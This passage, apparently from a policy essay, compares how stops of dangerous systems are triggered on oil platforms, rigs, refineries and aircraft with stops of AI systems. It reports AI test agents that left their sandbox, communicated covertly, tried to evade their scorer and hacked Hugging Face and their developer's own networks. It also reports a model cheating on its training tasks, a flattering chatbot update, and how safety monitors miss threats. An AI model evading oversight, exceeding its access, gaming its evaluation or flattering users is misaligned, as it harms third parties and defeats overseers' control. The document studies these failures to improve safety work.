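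The Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, already required such a link. Under the rule, brokers must use controls that they direct themselves to block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits before those orders reach an exchange. The commission fined Knight $12 million in 2013 in its first case under the rule. Every broker has to accept the expense and the occasional blocked order, so none gains by leaving the controls out. But unlike a trading halt, this stop depends on each firm installing it properly.

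### Which AI systems meet the conditions

An automatic stop needs a measurable variable that tracks the harm, a threshold agreed before anyone knows whom a stop will hurt, and a known safe state. AI systems differ widely in how many of these they have.

| AI system | Measurable variable | Agreed threshold | Known safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Orders, positions, losses | Yes, each broker must set limits | Mostly, though existing positions can still lose money |
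| Agent with access to company accounts | Spending, deletions, logins | Only the operator's own | Partly, because its tasks stay open |
| Chatbot asked about weapons | A filter's estimate of danger | Only the developer's own | Yes, it gives no answer |
| Agent that hides what it is doing | None that is reliable | No | Depends on what it has already done |

The first condition is the hardest to meet for general-purpose models. Temperature in a chemical vessel is closely tied to the danger, but a company can learn little from a count of requests about how people use a model's answers. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour, and agents built on its model then run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company measures its traffic accurately but learns of the campaign from journalists. Only then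 does it restore the old limit, which is an effective stop.

Monitors that judge an agent's behaviour come closer to measuring danger, but because dangerous sessions are rare, most of the stops they trigger can still be false alarms. The monitor mentioned earlier caught 94.7 percent of violations. Suppose that such a monitor also flags 1 percent of harmless sessions, and that one session in 10,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 sessions it would stop about 100 harmless ones and, usually, the dangerous one, so roughly 99 percent of its stops would be false alarms. That rate may be tolerable if each stop interrupts a single session for a minute, but it would be unreasonable to withdraw the whole model every time such a monitor raised an alarm.

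Requiring two monitors to agree, as a reactor does with its channels, would greatly reduce false alarms if the monitors were independent. Together they would stop about one harmless session in 10,000 and still catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones, so nearly half of the stopped sessions would be dangerous. But two monitors built on similar models, or reading the same logs, could miss the same dangerous sessions, just as poor maintenance affected both of Salem's breakers.

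Agents may also try to evade the measurement. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but Perez says they found a way to communicate, set up a message board and began trying to evade the automated scorer that graded them.

For the second condition, somebody other than the operator should at least review the threshold, because the operator has a reason to set it high. A simple measure is easier to agree on. Few people would object to a cap on how much an agent can spend in an hour, but experts could argue for months about how dangerous a model's answers have to be before its developer withdraws it. OpenAI would have to settle that question for its planned automatic shutdowns for severe issues.

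Fukushima showed that a reactor can still need working cooling pumps to stay safe after it has shut down successfully. A hospital that relies on an AI system similarly needs a fallback that keeps running when the model stops, such as another model or staff with paper forms.

Automatic stops therefore work better for enforcing narrow limits on an agent's money, speed and access than for deciding to withdraw a whole model. An operator could apply the reactor's moving limit to an agent's permissions. They would shrink automatically whenever a task ended or a monitor detected a possible problem, and only a person could widen them again, using a control that the agent couldn't reach.

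## Stops left to people on oil platforms, in refineries and in cockpits

Automatic stops are suited to enforcing narrow limits, so a person will often have to decide whether to halt a whole system. Oil companies, refineries and airlines have left such decisions to people for decades. In some of their worst accidents, someone had the means and authority to stop the operation but did so late or not at all.

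People in that position may not stop because they don't know about the danger, don't know they have the authority, fear blame, or don't want to lose production. The earlier inequality helps to separate these causes. If *C*, the private cost of stopping, fell to zero, anyone who saw even a slight danger would gain by stopping. If people still wouldn't have stopped, the problem was information or authority; otherwise it was incentive. Fear of blame counts as an incentive here because blame falls on the person who stops, and so is part of *C*, even when the company loses nothing.

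### Why Claymore kept pumping

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On the evening of July 6, 1988, a pump that sent liquids into its export pipeline failed. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that without this pump or its spare, Piper and two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, would have had to shut down. The night shift started the spare, not knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve during maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded at about 10 p.m., and 167 people died in the disaster.

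The Claymore and Tartan platforms kept producing oil during the fire on Piper Alpha. All three platforms shared a pipeline to shore, and oil leaking from it was feeding the fire. SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind accidents, uses the findings of Lord Cullen's public inquiry to retrace Claymore's delay in shutting down.

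Claymore's manager heard about Piper's distress call at about 10 p.m. and assumed that Piper could control the fire. At about 10:15 the production chief, who had news from a firefighting vessel near Piper, asked to shut the oil line in case oil escaped into the flames. They knew by then that Piper had stopped producing, but the pressure in Claymore's pipelines was steady, so the manager kept the line open. The production chief raised the question again at 10:20 and at 10:30, by which time people on Claymore could see a glow in Piper's direction. At about 10:50 another explosion engulfed Piper. The manager was then on a satellite call to a director onshore, who gave the order to shut down.

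The manager later testified to having made the decision without consulting anyone. Cullen concluded instead that the manager had not wanted to take responsibility for a shutdown, and that the order from shore brought it about. Even then, Claymore shut down over about ten minutes from 11 p.m. to avoid trouble with its compressors, although an emergency shutdown would have worked at once. Tartan closed its main export valve at 11:52.

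The first 20 minutes probably mattered most. At about 10:20 the fire burst the gas line from Tartan, and the line at first released about three tonnes of gas a second, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. Cullen thought the line would probably have held for longer if the other platforms had stopped pumping oil before then, but he was less sure what stopping later would have achieved. To stop Claymore's oil before the line burst, its manager would have had to agree to the first request within about five minutes.

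Under the company's manual, Claymore's manager had the authority to shut down without consulting anyone, but a platform in trouble was expected to tell the others when to stop. The first explosion had destroyed Piper's control room. The manager said a request from Piper would have been enough reason to shut down. Cullen believed that regular training in how to respond to a major accident on a neighbouring platform would have prevented much of the indecision.

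The companies had good reason to want a stop. Occidental ran both Piper and Claymore and owned 36.5 percent of Piper. Texaco, which ran Tartan, owned at least 23.5 percent of Piper. Lost production may still have weighed on the manager, but SINTEF found that Cullen's report did not specifically address incentives, so it is hard to say how much. Even if the manager thought the danger was small, he would have had no reason to turn down the production chief unless he saw some drawback to stopping. That drawback could have been the lost oil, the compressors or the prospect of having shut down a platform without being asked.

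### Who could disconnect the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and 11 people died. The rig's last resort was an emergency disconnect system, which could seal the well and release the rig from it at the press of a button.

It was not clear who could order this. An installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to a well, and the ship's master took over when it was travelling or in an emergency. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces the divided command to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered.

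After the explosions, the supervisor in charge of the underwater equipment came to the bridge and said, "I'm EDSing", meaning that it was time to disconnect. The master answered, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing." A well site leader standing at the panel first said that the crew had shut the well, then told the supervisor to hit the button, and the supervisor did. About five minutes later the installation manager arrived, and the master asked for permission to disconnect, not knowing that the master already had the authority to do it.

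This confusion probably made no difference to the outcome. The panel appeared to run through the correct sequence, but the system had no hydraulic power and the signal never left the panel. An earlier delay mattered more. Abnormal pressures appeared over roughly 50 minutes before the blowout, but the people monitoring the well did not at first recognise that oil and gas were entering it. The crew manually closed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, but oil and gas had already passed it, according to CSB (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board.

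An officer on the bridge could also have shut down the engines when the gas alarms sounded, which might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. She had no training or procedure for this, and the choice was not obvious, because without engines the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well.

The crew had set certain gas detectors to report to the control panel without sounding, so that false alarms would not wake people. They had also bypassed a safety feature that cut power to a drilling control panel when gas might get in, because it kept shutting the panel down unnecessarily. The chief electrician had heard that this bypass had been in place for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

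The well was weeks behind schedule and the rig cost around $1 million a day. Earlier that day, this may have influenced how the crew and BP, which had hired the rig, read a second pressure test after the first gave uncertain results. They judged the well sound. Cost explains little of what happened on the bridge after the explosions. People there could see that the rig was on fire, but they disagreed about whether the well was shut and who should decide.

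### Thirty-two alarms at La Porte

Four workers died at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, on November 15, 2014, after workers opened drain valves inside a building and released nearly 24,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical.

Gas detectors had raised 32 alarms in the preceding 17 hours, according to CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). The unit had been down since Monday, and staff were trying to clear a blocked pipe to restart it. Their work released some gas, so they attributed the alarms to it.

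Early on Saturday, hot water on the outside of the pipe cleared the blockage without the staff realising it. Liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste-gas pipes and raised the pressure there. According to CSB, staff thought they had a routine pressure problem unrelated to the blockage. AIHA's *Final Report on 2014 Fatal Chemical Release Outlines Safety Deficiencies* adds that they believed the liquid in the waste-gas pipes was mostly water and that they had drained these pipes inside the building before.

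People can smell methyl mercaptan at 2 parts per billion, and the legal exposure limit is 5,000 times higher. Workers who often smelled it without being harmed had learned to treat the smell as normal. The detectors raised an alarm only at 25 parts per million, two and a half times the legal limit. The building had no warning lights or sirens, so anyone inside relied on someone at the control board to pass on the alarm.

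The four workers would probably have died even if stopping had no downside. The unit was already idle, so leaving the building would only have delayed the restart, and nobody realised there was a reason to leave. The Chemical Safety Board also found that the plant's bonus scheme may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries and near misses. That could have hidden earlier problems from managers, but it does not explain the mistake that night. Staff who review alarms from a monitor for AI agents could also get into the habit of dismissing them if most are false.

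### Why pilots land anyway

Flight recorders let airlines count missed stops even when no harm follows. An airline's rules set a height, often 1,000 feet, by which a descending aircraft must be lined up with the runway, at the right speed and rate of descent, and ready to land. If it isn't, the approach is unstable, and the pilots are supposed to go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

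Pilots rarely go around when an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that only about 3 percent of those end in a go-around. Of 10,000 approaches, about 400 should therefore end in a go-around, but only about 12 do.

To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots and 128 airline managers. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that pilots had little awareness of the risks and did not see the criteria as realistic, and that managers were largely disengaged. Only 164 of the 880 visitors to the managers' survey completed it. The researchers took this as a first sign of disengagement, but it also makes the sample less reliable.

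Pilots have a strong incentive to avoid a crash because they are on the aircraft. Their own experience probably misleads them more than any incentive does. Suppose two flights per million have an accident, roughly the airlines' rate at the time. About 65 percent of accidents happen during approach and landing. Even if all of those followed unstable approaches, only about one unstable approach in 31,000 would end in an accident. A pilot with 15,000 landings would have flown about 600 unstable approaches, and would have had about a 98 percent chance of continuing them all without an accident.

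Going around is also risky. Flight crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If pilots always followed the rule, go-arounds after unstable approaches would rise from 12 to 400 in every 10,000 approaches, and at the same rate the potentially hazardous ones would rise from about one to 40. Few of these would be accidents, but pilots have some reason to think that the rule requires too many go-arounds. Blajev and Curtis accept that the Foundation's guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low, and they propose new criteria for airlines to test.

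The report also estimates that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents, which may be too high. It reaches that figure by taking 83 percent of the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing. But the 83 percent comes from a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and these make up only about a third of accidents. Applying it only to excursions gives a share closer to 27 percent. Elsewhere the report cites a percentage similar to the 83 for all approach and landing accidents, so it is unclear which estimate is better. Just over half of landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, and following the rule on unstable approaches would not prevent those.

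Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for going around, which removes one possible reason not to do it. But Blajev and Curtis say that non-compliance with go-around policies has been steady for many years, so these promises cannot have changed much across the industry, though they may have helped at particular airlines. Pilots who land from an unstable approach usually face no questions either, so landing is still the easier choice.

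Blajev and Curtis therefore want managers to set targets for compliance and to follow up every unstable landing, again without punishment. They think automatic alerts could be the most effective measure, because an alert leaves less to the judgement of a busy pilot. They also expect attitudes to change more easily if the whole industry acts together, although several airlines have already started on their own.

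### A leak at Chevron's refinery

When a pipe began to leak at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on August 6, 2012, the refinery already had a policy that let any employee stop unsafe work. Corrosion had thinned the pipe, which carried hot oil from a distillation column. No valve could isolate the leak, so the only way to stop it was to shut down the unit. Staff kept the unit running while they removed insulation to find the source.

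The pipe broke open more than two and a half hours after workers discovered the leak, and a cloud of vapour surrounded 19 employees. All of them survived, but around 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment over the following weeks.

The leak was visible, but nobody at the scene knew how weak the pipe had become. The Chemical Safety Board found that employees were less willing to use their stop-work authority in a 2010 company survey than in one from 2008. It also gave general reasons why stop-work policies fail. People may believe that somebody more senior should decide, hesitate to delay the work, or fear reprisals.

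The table compares the causes in each case. Several of these judgements are uncertain, because investigators rarely ask directly what the person who failed to make a stop would have lost by making one.

| Case | Missing information | Missing authority | Fear of blame | Cost of stopping | If stopping had been free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claymore | How quickly the fire would spread | None | Probable | Possible | Probably an earlier stop |
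| Deepwater Horizon's disconnection | Whether the well was shut | Unclear command | No sign of it | Little, once the rig was on fire | The same confusion |
| La Porte | Where the chemical had gone | No sign of it | Little | Little, with the unit already down | Probably the same deaths |
| Unstable approaches | How risky it is to continue | None | Possible | Fuel, delay and the risks of going around | Some more go-arounds |
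| Chevron | How weak the pipe was | None on paper | Probable | Probable | Probably an earlier stop |

BP's costs from the Deepwater Horizon disaster eventually passed $60 billion, but the threat of higher damages would have done little to help the people on the bridge, because the master didn't know who was in command. At Claymore and Chevron, staff might have shut down earlier if their companies had rewarded early stops.

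### Giving more people the power to stop

California rewrote its safety rules for refineries after the Chevron fire, and the new rules took effect in October 2017. They allow any employee, including a contractor's, to refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury. Employees may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely. That operator has the authority to order the shutdown.

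The rule is most useful to an operator who wants to stop but expects a manager to object. A right to recommend a shutdown achieves much less if the person in charge refuses to stop. Claymore's production chief had raised the question of shutting down three times before the order came from shore. It is hard to tell whether the rule has led to earlier shutdowns at refineries, because large fires are too rare for a useful comparison.

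US rules for offshore drilling go further. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, regulators required companies to give everyone on a rig the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so at once. The Deepwater Horizon's master had to ask who was in charge. Each rig must now have one identified person with ultimate authority over the work, who decides when it may resume.

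Even so, people often don't use a power they have. According to Claymore's manager, the staff could have shut down production themselves, but they kept asking the manager to do it. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, had a stop-work policy before the blowout, but in a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, 46 percent thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A written promise of no reprisals may not reassure a contractor whose next job depends on the same supervisor.

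Reactor operators, by contrast, often trip their plants by hand. They practise on simulators, and their procedures tell them when to do it. Because an automatic system backs them up, they may be bringing the shutdown forward by only a few moments. A manager on Claymore had no such backup and had never rehearsed the decision.

Factory workers can also learn to stop a line that they once had to keep moving. At General Motors' car plant in Fremont, California, managers had insisted that the assembly line must never stop, even when workers saw defects. The plant closed in 1982. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture with Toyota, with mostly the same workforce, and any worker could now pull a cord to report a problem. Workers used it, and the plant soon made some of General Motors' best cars, so the workers had clearly not been the obstacle. Much else changed at the same time, including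 training and how managers treated staff, and the cord doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Pulling Toyota's cord does not usually halt the line immediately. It calls a team leader, who has until the car reaches a fixed point to solve the problem and cancel the stop. If the leader doesn't cancel it, that part of the line halts. Most pulls therefore disrupt production little, and a worker can ask for help without first being sure that the problem is serious. The short delay before stopping rarely hurts anyone, because the cord deals mainly with defects in cars.

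The cord also reverses what happens when the person in charge hesitates. Claymore kept producing until its manager agreed to stop, whereas Toyota's line stops unless the leader decides that it can continue. An AI company could similarly let any of its engineers restrict a suspect agent at once, with a full halt following in, say, ten minutes unless a named manager cancelled it and recorded why. The engineer would still need protection from reprisals, but would no longer have to persuade a reluctant manager before anything happened.

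## What AI companies have promised and how they have stopped systems

AI companies have also made promises about stopping, but most of these promises apply before a company releases a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024) described the pledge as a policy of halting development once a model passed a risk threshold.

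The companies that signed the pledge agreed in advance to stop building or releasing a model at a set limit, much as engineers set a trigger for shutting down a chemical plant. But the limits were not yet defined, and participants expected to define them before the next summit, in France early the following year. The pledge had no legal force and did not bind competitors that hadn't signed it. Because it covered the decision to build or release a model, a company could keep its word and still have no way to halt a model that millions of people were already using.

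Withholding a model is also easier than halting one in use. The company gives up sales it hoped for and may fall behind competitors, but it doesn't cut off people who already rely on the model.

### What the companies' own frameworks cover

The leading developers set out their own limits in safety frameworks. Perez finds that none of the current frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for stopping a model that is already running.

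Under its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind decides before deploying a model whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, and withholds the model if it is not. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest danger level, Critical, until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. If a model works against its developers, OpenAI's framework relies on containing it, for instance by restricting its permissions. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment "as needed", but only in two of three scenarios about its competitors.

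Anthropic has made a broader promise. Its October 2024 policy said the company would withdraw a deployed model and substitute a less capable one if it could not make the first one safe enough. Perez finds no provision for deployed models in the current version. Microsoft's 2022 standard tells developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each step would take to reach all users. But it assumes developers can do these things and doesn't require them to build the ability to do them.

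OpenAI has made a stronger commitment outside its own framework. It signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Signatories agree to withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

OpenAI's promise to halt development was partly tested in August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated environments, but development continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because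 of cyber risks. OpenAI could argue that it kept its promise, since it had not concluded that Astra was over the threshold and was tightening its safeguards anyway, and the promise's wording leaves OpenAI to judge both points.

### Who stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test of their hacking ability. No customer was using them, so OpenAI could have halted them without losing any business. OpenAI's own accounts, starting with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), show that it had several chances to do so before the attack.

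| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents | The leaders who handled the July 5 response did not grasp what the messages meant |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to the test | Staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
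| July 5 | OpenAI found that somebody had taken control of a shared software store | OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI halted the test and told Hugging Face |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI searched for remaining copies of the main model | OpenAI shut them down in stages |

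Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face told the local police about the attack before it learned whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own systems. From July 13 to 19, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster there.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It identified its agents three days later, nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after staff had advised against stopping the test. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee complained in a letter that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity as it happened (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

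OpenAI also needed nine days to find and shut down the last known copy of the model, even though it controlled the model and had strong reasons by then to stop it. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down one more version, which had been getting little use. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

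#### Why the test kept running

The likely downside of stopping on June 27 was a delay to research, which makes the commercial explanation for the missed stop fairly weak. Even if stopping had caused no delay, the staff on call would probably have given the same advice, because they did not see how dangerous the agents' behaviour was.

The way OpenAI classified the problem may have contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. A company that thinks a test has exposed a hole in its software will repair the hole and resume testing, as OpenAI did on July 7. It has a better reason to stop the agents if it thinks they are looking for holes. Within a day of the restart, the agents had found another way out.

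Incentives may have had more influence on what OpenAI chose to monitor. The company was already using software to read the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not do this in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. But it also had less reason to pay for monitoring because it would bear only part of the harm from an escape.

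Hugging Face had to find the intruder and replace stolen credentials. The agents had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive called for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences.

OpenAI's customers lost neither data nor service. The company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions. The missed stop therefore harmed OpenAI, largely through publicity and its own decision to pause, although the people on call in June could hardly have foreseen this.

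### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

In June the test continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. OpenAI has since reversed this default for the most severe alerts. Software now monitors agents' written reasoning and actions, and pages security staff and researchers at any hour when it finds signs of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

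The new rule would probably have stopped the test on June 27 if OpenAI had treated the alert as severe. The staff could not have shown that the alert was false, because they had correctly traced it to agents misusing the network. They then decided that the misuse was acceptable, a decision the rule would not let them make.

Pausing a test after an alert also makes sense financially. Suppose that a pause costs $50,000 in lost research time and a real escape would cost OpenAI $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds half a percent. A company can follow such a rule quite strictly for internal work, since a pause interrupts no paying customers, but it would be much harder to follow for a model that hospitals were using.

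Half an hour may still be too long. OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of suspicious activity coming to light, so agents could run for about an hour even if everyone met their deadlines. On July 11, an agent uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, and 29 minutes later agents were sharing the company's stolen credentials.

OpenAI's rule still needs a person to pause the activity, whereas Toyota's assembly line stops if the team leader does nothing. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page, and on tools to halt every test of a given type at once. These are steps towards the automatic shutdowns it has planned for severe problems.

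#### The pauses that followed

Soon afterward, on September 20, an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the company again stopped training its most advanced models and halted all other use of the most capable ones. Before restarting, it required engineers to confirm that they had closed the gap and then test the system further by attacking it themselves.

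This stop was much broader than the one OpenAI had decided against in June, though the known harm was much smaller. The August safeguards had failed to contain the agent, but the company had evidently become more willing to stop its systems. After two months of hearings, letters and headlines, failing to stop again would have been far more embarrassing than another pause. It is unclear how long that willingness will last once the attention fades.

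Anthropic has also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls the company the second of the leading AI developers to reveal such a pause. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Perez adds that at the end of August, Anthropic disclosed two earlier interruptions that it had not announced at the time. In February it had rolled back the training of a model that was cheating on its tasks, and in April it had frozen some of its training environments.

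Voluntary stops are therefore probably more common than public reports suggest, at least inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI lost time to their rivals during these pauses, which matters a good deal in a race to build the next model. But customers could keep using the models already on sale, so the pauses are only weak evidence that either company would withdraw one.

#### The logs that Congress did not get

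Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, asked OpenAI in August for logs of the July incident. OpenAI replied that engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026), but it didn't include the logs in its reply.

Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. OpenAI had given outside investigators six days of supervised access, and they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They could not look into the first warnings in May or the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own networks. Casar also wanted to know whether someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, as reported. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the report.

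The logs probably contain working attack methods and other companies' secrets, which is a good reason not to publish them in full but a weaker reason not to show them to lawmakers privately. The logs and the messages staff exchanged on June 27 could help settle whether the people on call misunderstood the alert or understood it and wanted to finish the test. OpenAI's published account is consistent with either explanation.

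### The update that OpenAI withdrew in days

OpenAI acted much faster when its own customers noticed the problem. On Friday, April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behavior. On Monday, it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about a day.

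OpenAI gave safety reasons, saying that the update could validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. It also raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence, and admitted giving too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in trials had liked it, and the company went ahead.

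The trials had suggested that people preferred the flattering version, which gave the company a commercial reason to release it and perhaps to keep it. But once users were mocking it in public, keeping it could have driven them away. The previous version was ready, so nobody had to go without the service. Withdrawing the update therefore cost the company very little, and may even have benefited it.

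The rollback shows that a company can reverse a change to a very popular product within days of releasing it. The company might act differently if customers were happy and the harm fell on other people, or if it had no safe earlier version to return to.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

A few well-known cases can't show how often harmful systems keep running. Perez's figure of roughly 80 percent comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model independently assessed whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved their disagreements using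 rules set in advance.

AI was incidental in 187 incidents. Nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32 percent |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24 percent |
| A court order | 41 | 17 percent |
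| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14 percent |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13 percent |

The category in the last row is the closest to a kill switch and also the smallest. Companies stopped systems more often than anyone else did, but their 76 decisions cover only about 6 percent of all the incidents.

The count depends on a narrow definition of a stop, which excludes apologies, later repairs and withdrawals after the harm is over. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. The count does include Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The two cases look similar, since both companies acted after the injury to prevent another, and a different rule could change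 how a fair number of incidents are classified.

#### What was missing

Perez also classified why the 972 systems kept running. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In 506, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to carry out a stop or require one. In the other 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology to stop the system. Perez found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

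The missing element varied greatly with the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Law or institution missing | Technology missing | Share missing law or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92 percent |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90 percent |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83 percent |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20 percent |

A deepfake that spreads on a social network is a typical informational harm. The physical harms include cases involving cars and robots, as well as 18 involving chatbots and similar systems, mostly self-harm or bad medical advice. For systems that act on their own over several steps, 30 of the 35 gaps were technical.

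Still, 32 percent of those autonomous systems were halted, compared with 18 percent of the least autonomous ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Most of these 120 incidents involved physical harm, and regulators can often order vehicles and robots out of service. The pattern may not hold for software agents like OpenAI's, which are rare in the data.

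#### How far to trust the figures

The database contains only what people reported. A company that stops a system before it hurts anyone may never appear in it, and Anthropic's interruptions in February and April would also be missing if the company had not disclosed them. The true share of dangerous systems that keep running could therefore be well below 80 percent. However, Perez's rules for close cases tend to count the system as stopped, and deciding those cases the other way would raise the share in the database to about 86 percent.

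The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Their agreement scores were 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed their answers in five. The division between missing law and missing technology is even less reliable, partly because Perez chose to treat harmful content on platforms as a legal gap. Someone who thought that platforms can't reliably filter such content would classify many of those cases as technical gaps.

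#### What the incidents say about incentives

Perez did not record what anyone would have lost by stopping, so the study can't show how often money was the reason for carrying on. Companies may have left some of the 340 stops unused to protect their revenue, but in other cases people may have failed to notice the harm or not known that they could act.

The 506 legal gaps may also involve an incentive problem. In these cases, Perez finds that the technology to stop the system existed but nobody could require its use. A company needs no new law to switch off its own product, so the operator may have been free to stop all along and preferred not to. Together with the 340 other cases, this makes 846 in which some means of stopping existed, or 87 percent of the systems that kept running.

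That is an upper limit on the cases where an operator's incentives could have decided the matter, and the true figure is probably much lower. Some operators were fraudsters who wanted the harm to happen. Others were public bodies, such as the American courts that kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, after critics had documented its errors and racial bias. Incentives may also explain why some operators never built the missing technology.

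To measure the effect of incentives, researchers would need to compare operators that faced similar evidence of danger but stood to lose different amounts by stopping. They would also need to know about the stops companies considered and rejected. Companies rarely publish those decisions, and the June 27 advice became public only because the agents later attacked someone else.

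## Stops ordered by governments

A government doesn't lose customers when it orders a company to halt its model. In the invented example, an official who counted everyone's losses would order the stop that the firm refused. Giving the decision to a government might therefore overcome the operator's reluctance.

A government-ordered stop works only if the official knows how likely the harm is, and the company usually has the best evidence. Officials may also hesitate because, like the engineer on duty, they can expect complaints the same day if they halt a popular product over a false alarm. Governments have ordered stops in other industries for decades, and some of those orders came late.

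### An airliner, a reactor and an oilfield

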